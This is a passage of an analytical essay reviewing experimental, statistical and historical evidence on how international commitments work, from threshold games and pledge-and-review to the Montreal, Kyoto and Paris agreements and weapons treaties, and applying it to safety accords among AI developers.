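Players who did not know the threshold proposed and pledged more, then contributed about half of what they had pledged. Their pledges were as precise as those in the other groups and no less binding. When the threshold was known, 98 percent of players contributed at least what they had pledged, compared with 18 percent when it was uncertain. The most common contribution in the uncertain version was ten chips, which is what players would give if they were willing to take the cheap precautions but not the expensive ones.

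Barrett and Dannenberg also made the size of the loss uncertain, anywhere from €10 to €20. All ten groups that knew the threshold but not the size of the loss avoided it, while all ten that knew neither failed. In the simplest version, two groups failed, each because a single player contributed much less than promised. Even a promise that nearly everyone has reason to keep can therefore fail if avoiding the loss depends on everyone keeping it.

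Cooperation may survive a little uncertainty about the threshold. With the payoffs above, a selfish player would still buy the expensive chips if the range of possible thresholds were about 15 chips wide rather than 100. Barrett and Dannenberg tested a similar cutoff in the amount of uncertainty in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* and found that behaviour changed sharply around it. According to *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, groups facing an uncertain threshold still cooperate more than groups facing no threshold.

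Nobody knows how capable a model has to be, or how careless its developer, before it causes a catastrophe, and unlike the students, developers have no agreed range or odds. Negotiators can set a limit in an agreement, for example on training computation, which makes it easier to see who has exceeded it. But this doesn't recreate the game with a known threshold, where falling short brought a certain loss on the player who caused it. A developer that slightly exceeds a negotiated limit will probably get a better model and no catastrophe, so the agreement has to include its own penalty. Barrett and Dannenberg suggest trade restrictions on those who stay out, or technical standards that become more valuable as more parties adopt them.

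### Letting players judge each other's pledges

One alternative to a legal penalty is pledge and review, in which each party sets its own target and the others examine its progress. The Paris Agreement on climate change works this way. In *An Experimental Investigation into ‘Pledge and Review’ in Climate Negotiations*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2016) tested pledge and review on 195 students in groups of five, again with cheap and expensive chips and an uncertain threshold. Each group chose a target, each player pledged, and then everyone contributed in two stages. In three of the four versions of the experiment, the players also graded each other on the German school scale, from 1 (very good) to 6 (insufficient), but the grades did not affect earnings.

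In every version, pledges fell short of the target and contributions fell short of the pledges. Review raised targets and pledges more clearly than it raised contributions. When players gave their grades before contributing or halfway through, contributions were not significantly higher than without review. When players gave their grades at the end, contributions were 19 percent higher, and the average chance of disaster fell from 84 to 62 percent. That difference was only borderline significant. If it is real, it must come from players expecting the grades, because they could no longer contribute once the grades came out.

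Players who graded each other before anyone had contributed gave better grades to those who pledged more, because they had nothing else to judge by. Players who graded halfway through judged contributions and ignored pledges. By the end, players who had pledged more got worse grades than others who had contributed the same amount. An AI summit that reviews companies' promises soon after they make them may likewise reward the companies that promise most.

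Grades also did little about the players who contributed almost nothing. The 11 groups that contributed at least 75 of their 100 chips had only one such player in total, while the six groups that did worst averaged between one and two each. Other members gave less in the second stage when they saw how little these players had contributed.

Barrett and Dannenberg found no sign that review harmed cooperation, and they recommend adding other measures to it rather than abandoning it. Review may work better if it has consequences. Lippert and Tremewan (2021) let either of two partners veto a joint project, so a partner who pledged too little risked losing it. In this form, pledge and review made cooperation more efficient in every setting they tried. But a veto works only where the reviewers can withhold something. OpenAI might be able to refuse a joint project with a careless rival, but it can't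 stop the rival from benefiting from OpenAI's caution.

### One commitment for everyone

*Focusing Climate Negotiations on a Uniform Common Commitment Can Promote Cooperation* (Schmidt and Ockenfels, 2021) provides the clearest evidence on how to design a commitment. Groups of four played a public-goods game in which players had different amounts of money and gained different amounts from the common fund. They first decided whether to join a negotiation, then bargained by computer for three minutes, then invested.

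Schmidt and Ockenfels compared three kinds of negotiation. In the first, each player made an individual commitment. In the second, the players negotiated a package with a separate figure for each of them, which took effect only if they all accepted it. In the third, each player proposed one minimum for everybody, and the lowest proposal applied to all.

The software enforced the commitments in some groups, while players in others could break them without penalty. The figures below are percentages of the investment that would have been best for the group, and they include players who stayed out of the negotiation.

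| | Promised, enforced | Invested, enforced | Promised, not enforced | Invested, not enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual commitments | 40 | 45 | 65 | 34 |
| Tailored package | 33 | 48 | 25 | 34 |
| One minimum for all | 73 | 83 | 78 | 52 |

Players who set their own commitments promised less but invested more when those commitments were enforced. Judging the two systems by promises alone would therefore favor the one that produced less investment.

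Negotiating a common minimum raised investment more than enforcement did. A common minimum without enforcement produced more investment (52 percent) than individual commitments with enforcement (45 percent). Enforcement also had a larger effect under a common minimum, where it added 31 percentage points to investment, than under individual commitments, where it added 11, because it only holds players to what they promised, which may be little.

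The single minimum works by making each player's offer conditional on the others'. Suppose four developers propose ten, eight, six and four weeks of testing, so all of them must do at least four. If the last developer raises its proposal to six, it must do two more weeks, but the minimum for each of the other three also rises by two. It also doesn't risk doing six weeks while another signatory does four. With an individual commitment, the same developer would take on two more weeks without requiring any more from the others.

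Tailored packages instead failed because negotiators agreed on one only 43 percent of the time. Each wanted the others to pay more, and no division stood out as the obvious one. When they did agree, they committed to 87 percent of the best investment, almost as much as under the common minimum.

A further test by Schmidt and Ockenfels supports this explanation. When all four players were identical, an equal split was the obvious choice, and tailored packages did about as well as a common minimum (58 and 57 percent). However, the common minimum had produced 83 percent among unequal players, so its advantage varies considerably with the details of the game.

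The rule that the lowest proposal wins also gives the least willing negotiator a lot of power. Schmidt and Ockenfels acknowledge that, among 192 countries, some would propose next to nothing. They suggest starting with a smaller group of major players and using rewards and penalties to bring in others later. A handful of AI developers would be easier to manage, but a single developer that wanted no testing could still bring the minimum down to zero.

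A common minimum may also correct a weakness in systems of individual pledges. *Collective minimum contributions to counteract the ratchet effect in the voluntary provision of public goods* (Alt, Gallier and colleagues, 2022) studied a rule, modelled on the Paris Agreement, that parties may never lower their commitments. The rule alone reduced cooperation, perhaps because players who cannot lower their commitments later have reason to start low. Adding a binding minimum for everyone improved the results.

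By this standard, developers' promise in Seoul to publish their own frontier safety frameworks is closer to a set of individual commitments, because each company decides what its framework requires. The White House accord's deadline for hiring an auditor is closer to a common minimum, because it is the same for all six companies. In climate negotiations, the price of carbon is a natural candidate for a common measure, but AI developers have nothing comparable. They could agree on a number of weeks of testing or a share of spending, but a company could fill the weeks with easy tests.

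These experiments provide less evidence about shared principles. In Schmidt and Ockenfels's game, all three kinds of commitment were exact amounts of money, and in the other games players pledged numbers of chips. Comparing individual with common commitments therefore does not show how vague commitments perform against specific ones. A vague promise would presumably have done no better than an exact individual one, since it would have been just as one-sided and harder to check, but this is an inference from the models, not an experimental result.

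### From students to companies

Schmidt and Ockenfels paid their participants about €20 each for 90 minutes. A student who kept an unenforced promise gave up only a few euros, whereas a developer that delays a finished model may give up billions, and its chief executive has to explain the decision to investors who never made the promise. Some of the students' cooperation came from honesty or generosity, since selfish players would have invested nothing without enforcement. This part of their cooperation seems least likely to carry over to companies.

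Other results depend less on conscience. Even a selfish player should keep a pledge when falling short would trigger a known disaster, and should make a high proposal when a common minimum is enforceable and at least three of the four players have joined. Companies that calculate more carefully than students might follow these incentives more closely. The advantage of a common minimum without enforcement is less certain to carry over to companies, because it relied on players keeping promises they could profitably break.

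Enforcement was also unrealistically good. The software rejected any investment below the promised amount, and players could not dispute what counted as a contribution. In the pledge and review experiment, every player saw exactly what the others had contributed. Barrett and Dannenberg point out that real countries state their climate pledges in different terms, which makes it hard to tell whether similar countries are making similar sacrifices. Developers' safety work is at least as hard to compare. The experiment with Colombian villagers, who faced a one in sixteen chance of inspection, may better indicate how well a new and understaffed regulator could enforce an agreement.

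In other ways, cooperation is harder in the laboratory than it would be for companies. The students were anonymous and most would never deal with each other again, while the heads of the leading developers know one another, negotiate for months and have reputations to protect. The experimental groups, of four to ten people, are also closer in size to the number of frontier developers than to the number of countries in a climate treaty. Behaviour in these games can also match behaviour outside the laboratory. Fehr and Leibbrandt (2008) found that Brazilian fishers who contributed more in a public-goods game also used nets with larger holes, which let young fish escape.

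Experimenters also decide what the players negotiate about. Schmidt and Ockenfels assigned each group one kind of commitment. Real developers would first have to agree on which kind to discuss, and a company that expected to do less under individual pledges could hold out for those. A government could settle that disagreement by setting the agenda, as the experimenters did.

Governments would also have to protect people outside the agreement. In these games, the players receive all the benefits of cooperation, so whatever is best for the group counts as success. By this measure, four companies that agreed on a minimum price for their models would be cooperating well, even though their customers would pay more.

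## Statistical studies of whether treaties work

Researchers cannot assign treaties to countries as experimenters assign rules to students, so they usually compare countries that joined a treaty with those that stayed out, adjusting for other differences such as wealth. These studies have the advantage of covering real governments with a lot at stake. However, governments choose which treaties to join, and that choice can make a treaty look much more or less effective than it is.

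### How a useless treaty can look effective

Suppose that 100 countries can join a treaty banning some practice. Half are willing to give it up and half are reluctant. Whether or not they join, 90 percent of the willing countries and 20 percent of the reluctant ones obey the ban, so the treaty has no effect. But most of the countries that join are willing ones, so members obey the ban more often than non-members.

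| | Joined | Of these, obey | Stayed out | Of these, obey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Willing | 40 | 36 | 10 | 9 |
| Reluctant | 10 | 2 | 40 | 8 |
| All | 50 | 38 (76%) | 50 | 17 (34%) |

A researcher who saw only the bottom row would conclude that the treaty raised compliance by 42 percentage points. Comparing countries only with others that were equally willing to comply would show that the treaty had no effect, but no database records how willing a government is.

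This selection problem can also make a treaty look harmful. If ten willing countries and 40 reluctant ones had joined, perhaps because the reluctant governments wanted good publicity, the same useless treaty would seem to lower compliance by 42 points.

A long-running dispute about selection concerns Article VIII of the treaty that governs the International Monetary Fund (IMF). A country that accepts the article promises, among other things, not to restrict payments to foreigners for current transactions such as imports. It cannot formally withdraw its acceptance, but the IMF does not directly punish countries that never accept. Simmons argued in 2000 that governments accept the article to reassure markets, because breaking this public promise would damage their reputations.

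*Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (von Stein, 2005) reanalysed Simmons's data, which cover up to 133 countries from 1967 to 1997. Countries that had accepted the article restricted payments in 26 percent of yearly observations, compared with 76 percent for other countries. After adjusting for economic and other differences, Simmons estimated the effect of acceptance at up to 27 percentage points, about half the raw gap.

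Von Stein doubted even that figure because of the timing. Among countries that eventually signed, the share with restrictions fell from 70 to 31 percent in roughly the four years before they signed. The IMF generally urged countries to lift their restrictions before signing, so they had often already changed their policy by the time they signed. To correct for this, von Stein used a model that allows for unmeasured influences on both signing and behaviour, such as a government's belief in open markets. In this model, selection accounted for between 31 and 95 percent of the apparent effect. Signing still made restrictions 13 percentage points less likely in the first year after a country had lifted them, but the effect almost disappeared after that.

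Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, replied that a treaty can both screen out governments that don't intend to comply and hold the rest to their promise when they are later tempted to break it. Some governments may also lift restrictions early because they plan to sign, in which case the treaty would be partly responsible for the improvement before signature. Simmons and Hopkins also pointed out that von Stein had changed several parts of the original model at once. When they removed only the correction for selection, the estimated effect rose by no more than four points. Most of the gap between the two results came from other choices, especially how the time since a country's last restriction was modeled.

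Simmons and Hopkins then paired countries that signed with similar countries that didn't, matching them on past restrictions, economies and signs of political will, such as openness to foreign capital. They found good matches for only 42 to 47 of 66 signatories. A year after signing, these countries were 24.2 percentage points less likely to have restrictions than their matches, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 3.9 to 43.1 points, so the effect could be anywhere from negligible to very large. Matching also cannot remove unmeasured differences between countries. Although Article VIII is a precise commitment, researchers using the same three decades of data could not agree on how much the commitment itself changed.

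### What the pooled studies found

Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022), in *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, combined studies of this kind from many fields. They searched 24,096 records and found 224 studies that had measured the effects of treaties. Of these, 82 gave enough detail to pool, providing 199 estimates covering 53 treaties. Those 53 were not a random sample of the more than 250,000 treaties that governments have made.

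Hoffman and colleagues found that only treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. They found no significant effect in the intended direction for treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security. Poirier and Hoffman report in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* that the studies linked the GATT, a trade treaty, with less child labour, and the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child with more.

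The convention is unlikely to have increased child labour. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that repressive governments may sign human rights treaties for the diplomatic rewards, knowing that they will face few consequences for breaking them. If governments with poor records are more eager to sign, the convention could look harmful even if it had no harmful effect, as with the invented treaty with 40 reluctant members. Pooling more studies does not remove this bias if many of them share it.

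The scoring may also have favoured trade. Because the studies measured everything from exports to child health, the reviewers converted each result into a Z-statistic, which is normally the estimated effect divided by its standard error, a measure of uncertainty. It shows how clearly an effect stands out from chance, not how large it is. For example, if a study of thousands of trading partners finds that a treaty raised trade by 2 percent, with a standard error of 0.5, its Z-statistic is 4. If a study of 30 countries finds that another treaty cut pollution by 20 percent, with a standard error of 15, its Z-statistic is only 1.3. Trade researchers usually have more data, and economists have published more than 2,500 estimates of the World Trade Organization's effect on trade. Poirier and Hoffman accept that some treaties in the other fields may lack rigorous studies, a milder conclusion than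 the original paper's title.

The reviewers also compared treaties by design. Outside trade and finance, the only design choice that seemed to help was enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion from a treaty body. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency were not associated with better results. In the Nautilus interview *Do International Treaties Work?*, Poirier added that trade and finance treaties worked with or without enforcement.

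Before they had results, the reviewers planned to compare treaties with and without enforcement, so they are less likely to have found the pattern by trying many comparisons. However, their published plan, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, counted "naming and shaming" as enforcement, while Poirier's later definition requires a court, committee or other legal authority that can impose a specific consequence. Governments also choose whether to include enforcement. They may accept it mainly when they already expect to comply, which would make it look more effective than it is. If they reserve it for problems where cheating is tempting, the comparison would understate its value.

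Koremenos's finding about expiry dates in *Contracting around International Uncertainty* shows that negotiators fit a treaty's design to the problem it addresses. A simple comparison of treaties with and without a given feature therefore also compares treaties that address different problems.

Treaties negotiated in smaller forums had larger effects, and Poirier said groups of fewer than about five countries did better than groups of hundreds. This may be because larger forums have to weaken a text until everyone accepts it, but it may also be because small groups consist of countries that already agree.

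Studies found larger effects when they measured from the signing of a treaty than from its ratification or entry into force. Most treaties do not bind a country when it signs, so Poirier and Hoffman infer that the attention and persuasion surrounding negotiations may matter more than legal force. Another possible explanation is that governments comply best around the time they sign. In the IMF data, countries were less likely to have restrictions in the year they signed Article VIII than at any other time, partly because the IMF generally did not let them sign while restrictions remained.

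The review covered only treaties, so its results cannot show that non-binding agreements would have done better. They do suggest that legal force alone often achieves little. The results also leave out the time and effort spent on negotiations that never produce a treaty. For example, talks on a UN plastics treaty collapsed for a second time in August 2025, according to Utrecht University's *Global environmental treaties are paralysed*, and a database of treaties would not record those years of work.

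### Binding and non-binding rules compared

Few researchers have used statistics to compare legal forms directly. The International Regimes Database, which Breitmeier, Young and Zürn presented in a 2006 book, makes this possible for environmental agreements. It divides 23 regimes (treaties and the rules and bodies that grow around them) into 92 parts. Experts answered more than 200 questions about each part, including whether its rules were mostly binding, how demanding they were, and how much the regime had contributed to compliance and solving the problem.

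In *The Effectiveness of International Environmental Regimes*, Breitmeier, Underdal and Young (2011) calculated how strongly these features were correlated. A correlation of 1 means that two features always rise together in a straight line, 0 means that they have no linear relationship, and a negative correlation means that one tends to fall as the other rises. The figures below are averages from analyses that each adjusted for one other factor, such as how well people understood the problem.

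| Feature of the regime | Correlation with its contribution to compliance | Correlation with its contribution to solving the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Deep or dense rules | 0.40 | 0.33 |
| Improving knowledge of the problem | 0.28 | 0.22 |
| Legally binding rules | 0.05 | −0.27 |
| Managing breaches instead of punishing them | 0.04 | −0.08 |

Regimes with deep or dense rules did better on both compliance and progress on the problem. Binding rules barely raised compliance and were associated with less progress. Breitmeier and colleagues suggest that governments may resist binding commitments as the rules become more demanding, but they found only weak support for this. Governments might also choose binding rules for harder problems. Neither explanation would mean that making a given rule binding weakens it.

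The database also does not support Hoffman's finding on enforcement, because regimes that managed breaches did about as well as those that punished them. But the two sources measure success differently. Hoffman and colleagues pooled statistical estimates, while the database relies on experts' judgement of what would have happened without the regime. An expert who admires a regime may rate both its rules and its results highly, which would inflate the correlation between depth and results. Most of the soft rules in the database also belong to regimes founded on binding treaties, so they provide little evidence about a free-standing declaration such as the Dumfries House Principles.

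Case studies suggest why soft rules might sometimes be more ambitious. *Soft Law, Hard Law, and Effective Implementation of International Environmental Norms* (Skjærseth, Stokke and Wettestad, 2006) compared efforts to protect the North Sea, reduce cross-border air pollution, and limit fishing subsidies. Governments agreed on ambitious norms more easily in soft-law bodies, mainly because those bodies were flexible, and less because governments could avoid ratification at home or were unconcerned about the cost of complying. This is evidence about how ambitious an agreement's text can be, but governments may still fail to carry it out.

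Governments do sometimes implement soft rules. In *Soft Law, Solid Implementation?*, Soltvedt studies how Norway carried out six non-binding recommendations from the Arctic Council, and disputes the common view that members largely ignore such recommendations. Soltvedt considers whether precise wording, monitoring and the involvement of affected groups influenced what Norway did. One country's record cannot show how a less willing government would respond to the same recommendations.

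*The relative effectiveness of overlapping international institutions* gives a better idea of what enforcement can add. It compares two air pollution rules, an EU directive and the UN's Sofia Protocol, the 1988 agreement on nitrogen oxides. It uses difference-in-differences, a method that compares how two groups change over time. If emissions fall by 30 percent in countries under a rule and by 20 percent in similar countries outside it, the rule's estimated effect is 10 percentage points, assuming that emissions in both groups would have changed at the same rate without the rule.

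By this method, the directive cut emissions more than the protocol did. The protocol had seemed to work only because many of its members were also subject to EU rules, which shows that a weak agreement can easily get credit for the effects of a stronger one covering the same parties. The study calls the protocol "soft" because it relies on managing breaches, but it is a binding treaty. The result therefore concerns enforcement, not the difference between binding and voluntary rules. The study considers enforcement a likely reason for the directive's success.

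### Applying the results to AI developers

An AI accord gives researchers far fewer cases than a treaty does. Suppose six developers sign an accord and six others do not. A year later, five of the signatories and two of the others have hired outside auditors. Even if the accord had made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in the signatories' favour about one time in eight. The two groups would probably also differ from the start, because companies tend to volunteer for promises they expect to keep.

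Frequent releases could partly make up for the small number of companies. An evaluator could record how long each developer tests every model, then compare the change among signatories with the change among other developers. The records would have to start well before the accord, since developers might change their behaviour before signing, as the IMF's members did up to four years ahead. The comparison could still mislead if new models needed more testing for reasons unrelated to the accord, or if a new law took effect at the same time. Twenty releases from one company provide less information than one release from each of twenty companies, because the same managers make the decisions.

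Treaty studies may understate how much binding rules can affect companies. Governments that break treaties seldom face an authority that can fine them, but developers already operate under courts and regulators that can. In this respect, a statute is more like the EU directive than like a typical UN treaty. The disappointing results for treaties are more relevant to agreements between governments than to laws that bind developers.

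In the Oslo-Seattle Project's 37 usable cases, which Breitmeier and colleagues compare with their own, the odds of significant improvement in behaviour were nineteen to one when a capable institution dealt with a well-understood problem and the parties' interests did not clash badly. The odds were one to eight when a weak institution faced a poorly understood problem and a severe clash of interests. Sharing accident reports looks more promising than holding back powerful models because it is closer to the first case, while holding back models is closer to the second.

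A treaty can also be useful for screening who joins. The IMF encouraged countries to lift restrictions before they accepted Article VIII, so acceptance was a sign of good policy whether or not the commitment changed what they did afterwards. An AI accord could similarly admit only developers that had already hired an auditor and published the first results. Customers and insurers would then know that every member had taken these steps. The most careless developers might never apply, so they would still require another approach.

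## Treaties compared: ozone, climate and weapons

Statistical studies cannot easily separate what a treaty did from what its members would have done anyway. Another approach is to follow one problem through successive agreements of different kinds. The results are also hard to interpret, because when governments change the form of an agreement, something else has usually changed too, such as the science, the technology or who is in power.

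### Ozone

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases in many spray cans and refrigerators, would rise into the stratosphere and release chlorine that destroys ozone. The Vienna Convention of March 1985 committed its parties to do research, exchange information and take "appropriate measures", but did not require them to cut any chemical. Negotiators had failed to agree on limits. The United States, Canada and the Nordic countries wanted everyone to restrict CFC spray cans, as they already had, while the European Community wanted everyone to adopt its own cap on production capacity. World production of the two main CFCs rose in 1986 and again in 1987.

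The Montreal Protocol of September 1987 required industrialised countries to freeze their consumption of CFCs at the 1986 level and then halve it by the end of the 1990s. Consumption means production plus imports minus exports, so a country could not meet its target by closing a factory and importing instead. Each chemical counted towards the limits according to how much ozone it destroys, so governments could choose which uses to give up first. The protocol could take effect only once countries with two-thirds of world consumption had joined, so no country risked being bound almost alone.

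Trade measures made it expensive to stay out of the treaty. Members had to stop importing CFCs from non-members, later to stop exporting CFCs to them, and to ban imports from them of products that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators. A non-member could avoid the bans by showing that it met the same limits. In the earlier example with six developers, outsiders do better than members. A trade ban reverses this if it costs an outsider more than joining would. The ban also costs outsiders more as membership grows, because they have fewer countries left to trade with.

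Developing countries got ten extra years to comply, but China and India still refused to join. In 1990 the members agreed to create a fund to pay the extra cost of switching to other chemicals. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Members still negotiate the fund's budget every three years. In November 2026 they settled on $695 million for 2027 to 2029, almost half of it carried over from earlier years, according to the treaty's Ozone Secretariat.

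Members can also tighten the limits without a new treaty. If they cannot reach consensus on a faster schedule for a chemical the protocol already covers, a two-thirds majority can adopt one, and it binds all members, including those who voted against it. Adding a new chemical takes an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. In September 1997 a single meeting adopted changes of both kinds. The adjustments took effect the following June, according to the UN's notice of them, *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1997). The amendment did not take effect until November 1999. Members had already used adjustments to replace the original 50 percent cut with a complete phase-out by 2000, and then to bring the date forward to 1996 for industrialised countries. The adjustment procedure gives a binding treaty some of the flexibility that Guzman and Meyer count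 as a reason to choose soft law.

When Russia announced in 1995 that it could not meet the Montreal Protocol's 1996 deadline, the other members restricted its CFC exports and donors paid to close its factories. The factories stopped production in 2000. This response combined the patient management that Chayes and Chayes recommend with the pressure that Downs and colleagues consider necessary.

The Ozone Secretariat reports that countries have phased out 99.5 percent of ozone-depleting substances. Chlorine from these substances in the Antarctic stratosphere has fallen by about a third, according to Infobae's *La NASA monitoreó el agujero de la capa de ozono* (2026). The ozone layer recovers more slowly because CFCs last for decades, and weather obscures the trend from year to year. The 2025 ozone hole was one of the weakest in over two decades. At its worst, the ozone deficit over the Antarctic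 was 36.7 million tons, against an average of 50.1 million for 1990 to 2010, according to the UN's weather agency, WMO (2026). The 2026 hole was the seventh largest on record by area, mainly because of unusually strong polar winds. A NASA scientist quoted in The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026) estimates that it would have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger if levels of these chemicals were still at their peak.

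Some of the remaining damage comes from chemicals that the protocol exempts because factories use them up in making other products. Negotiators assumed that only 0.5 percent would escape, but Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) find that far more do. Together with space debris, these emissions could delay the ozone layer's recovery by up to a decade, according to Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026). The Vienna Convention's general duty to protect the ozone layer also covers these emissions, but it has not stopped them.

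A sceptic could reply that the protocol's design hardly mattered, because CFCs were easy to give up. A few companies made most of them, and DuPont, the largest, could expect to sell the substitutes too. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the cuts would cost the country $21 billion and bring it benefits worth about $1.4 trillion, even if no other country made them. On those figures, the United States was not in a prisoners' dilemma. The preamble to *The Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* also notes that some countries and regions had already taken their own measures.

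Cheap substitutes cannot be the whole explanation, because few were on sale in 1987. DuPont had cut back its research around 1980, when regulation looked unlikely and customers had no reason to pay more for a safer chemical. The protocol's dated schedule created a market for one. But two other things changed between Vienna and Montreal: British scientists reported the Antarctic ozone hole two months after the Vienna signing, and DuPont backed international limits in 1986. Science and profit may therefore have contributed as much to the cuts in rich countries as the protocol's legal form did. They do not explain as well why China and India joined, because both countries held out until the members offered money.

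### Climate

The UN climate convention of 1992 began like the ozone treaties, with a general aim of preventing dangerous interference with the climate. Industrialised countries also accepted the aim of returning their emissions to 1990 levels, but the wording was loose enough that missing it had no legal consequences. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 then gave them targets for 2008 to 2012, which together amounted to a cut of about 5 percent from 1990. These targets were precise and legally binding, like Montreal's, but Kyoto had no trade measures against countries that stayed out.

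The United States signed the Kyoto Protocol but never ratified it. Before the talks finished, the Senate had voted 95 to 0 against any deal that seriously harmed the American economy or set no limits for developing countries. Canada ratified and promised to cut its emissions to 6 percent below the 1990 level, but by 2011 they were about 18 percent above it. The Canadian government estimated that buying enough emission credits to comply would cost about C$14 billion, and that December it gave notice of withdrawal, as the treaty allowed.

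Kyoto penalized a country that missed its target by requiring it to make up the shortfall, plus 30 percent, in the next period. But governments still had to negotiate the next period's targets, so a country could avoid the penalty by refusing a new target. Japan and Russia both refused targets for the second period, and the targets that were agreed covered only about 15 percent of world emissions. The amendment that created them came into force on 31 December 2020, the last day of that period.

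All 36 countries that remained bound by their first-period Kyoto targets met them, though nine did so only by buying credits. This resembles the easy compliance that Downs and colleagues warned about. The country most likely to miss its target had withdrawn, and Russia had promised only to keep its emissions at their 1990 level, although economic collapse had already cut them by more than 30 percent. Kyoto may still have had some effect. The economists Rahel Aichele and Gabriel Felbermayr estimated in 2012 that it reduced domestic emissions in countries with targets by about 7 percent. However, those countries also imported more goods whose production caused emissions elsewhere, so their total carbon footprint did not fall.

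The Paris Agreement of 2015 kept procedures legally binding but dropped binding targets. Each party must submit a target every five years and report on its progress, but it chooses the target itself and has no legal duty to reach it. On the last day of negotiations, the Americans had one "shall" changed to "should", because a binding target might have needed the Senate's consent.

| | Kyoto, first period | Paris |
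|---|---|---|
| Who set the targets | Governments jointly | Each government for itself |
| Legal duty | To meet the target | To have a target and report on it |
| Countries with targets | Under 40, all industrialised | Nearly all |
| Exits | The United States never ratified; Canada withdrew | The United States left in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and left again in 2026 |
| World carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels and industry | 24 billion tonnes in 1997, 35 billion in 2012 | 35.5 billion tonnes in 2015, 38 billion in 2025 |

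World emissions rose by about 2.4 percent a year between the signing of the Kyoto Protocol and the end of its first period, and by about 0.7 percent a year in the decade after the Paris Agreement. The looser terms of Paris do not explain the difference. China, which had no target under Kyoto, nearly tripled its emissions as it built factories and power stations during its economic boom. World emissions had also almost stopped growing between 2012 and 2015, before Paris. The price of solar power then fell, by about 90 percent in total from 2010 to 2023, which gave governments a reason to act that had little to do with their pledges.

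Paris clearly did better on participation. It also shows that a legal duty to follow a procedure can have little force, since about 95 percent of parties missed the February 2025 deadline for submitting new targets. Nor did the softer terms keep the United States in. It left even though its own government had chosen the only emissions target it had under the agreement, which suggests that domestic politics mattered more to these exits than legal force did. Kyoto and Montreal had much the same legal form but different results, which also suggests that other factors mattered more than legal force. When a commitment is demanding and countries face no penalty for staying out, making it binding may mostly determine which ones leave.

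### Biological and chemical weapons

Governments originally discussed biological and chemical weapons together. In 1968 Britain proposed dealing with biological weapons first, because talks on banning chemical weapons had stalled over how to verify compliance. The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, bans countries from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons. Its members also promised to keep negotiating a ban on chemical weapons, which took another twenty years.

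The ban on biological weapons is binding, but no inspectors check compliance. A country that suspects a breach can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Soviet government signed the convention and then expanded its secret programme until it employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024), a comparison of five security agreements, notes that defectors, rather than anything in the convention, exposed the programme. The Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted the programme existed in 1992.

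The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, is stricter. Members must declare their stockpiles and destroy them while inspectors from a permanent organisation in The Hague watch. The inspectors also visit chemical plants and can investigate alleged violations. The convention restricts trade in certain chemicals with non-members, much as the Montreal Protocol does for CFCs. These restrictions helped persuade American chemical companies to support the convention. The organisation has 193 members. By July 2023 they had destroyed all their declared stockpiles, more than 72,000 tonnes, although the United States and Russia both finished years after the final deadline of 2012.

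It is much easier for inspectors to confirm that a declared stockpile is gone than to find an undeclared one. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus, and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. Investigators later found that its forces had kept using chemical weapons, and other members suspended some of its rights in 2021. Any member can demand a short-notice "challenge inspection" of a suspicious site in another member state, but none ever has.

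Wasil and colleagues conclude from cases like these that verification is essential. The two conventions fit that conclusion, but other differences between them could also explain the results. Many armies no longer wanted their chemical weapons. The US Congress ordered the destruction of most of the American stockpile in 1985, eight years before the Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature, so some of the 72,000 tonnes would probably have been destroyed anyway. The convention also came after the Cold War, when Russia was more willing to admit foreign inspectors.

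Biological weapons are harder to inspect, too. A fermenter that makes vaccine can also grow anthrax, and a country that can produce weapons quickly needs little or no stockpile. After the 1991 Gulf War, UN inspectors had far more access to Iraq than any ordinary treaty would give them, yet Iraq did not admit until 1995 that it had made biological weapons. Inspectors might therefore have missed the Soviet programme, though a right to visit Sverdlovsk would have made the story about bad meat harder to sustain. When governments later negotiated an inspection system, the United States rejected it, partly to protect companies' secrets. AI is closer to this case than to chemical stockpiles, because the same computers can do permitted and forbidden work.

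### From the hotline to New START

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the US government took about twelve hours to receive and decode a message from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. In June 1963, the two governments agreed to install a direct teletype link. Like a common format for accident reports, the hotline needs no inspectors, so it is an obvious model for a channel between the United States and China on AI incidents.

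Six weeks later the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty with Britain. It bans nuclear tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, where other countries could detect them from a distance. The negotiators had wanted to ban every test, but underground explosions were hard to distinguish from earthquakes. The United States asked for seven inspections a year on Soviet territory and the Soviet Union offered three, so they left underground tests out of the treaty. Both superpowers stopped testing in the atmosphere, while France and China, which had not signed, continued.

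The treaty reduced fallout but did not slow the arms race. The superpowers moved their tests underground and carried out more after 1963 than before. The world's stock of nuclear warheads roughly doubled, to about 70,000 in 1986. Advocates of starting with easy measures can point out that later treaties were stricter. A 1972 agreement froze the number of missile launchers, a 1987 treaty eliminated a whole class of missiles, and START I in 1991 required large cuts in long-range weapons. But the first treaty to eliminate missiles came 24 years after the hotline.

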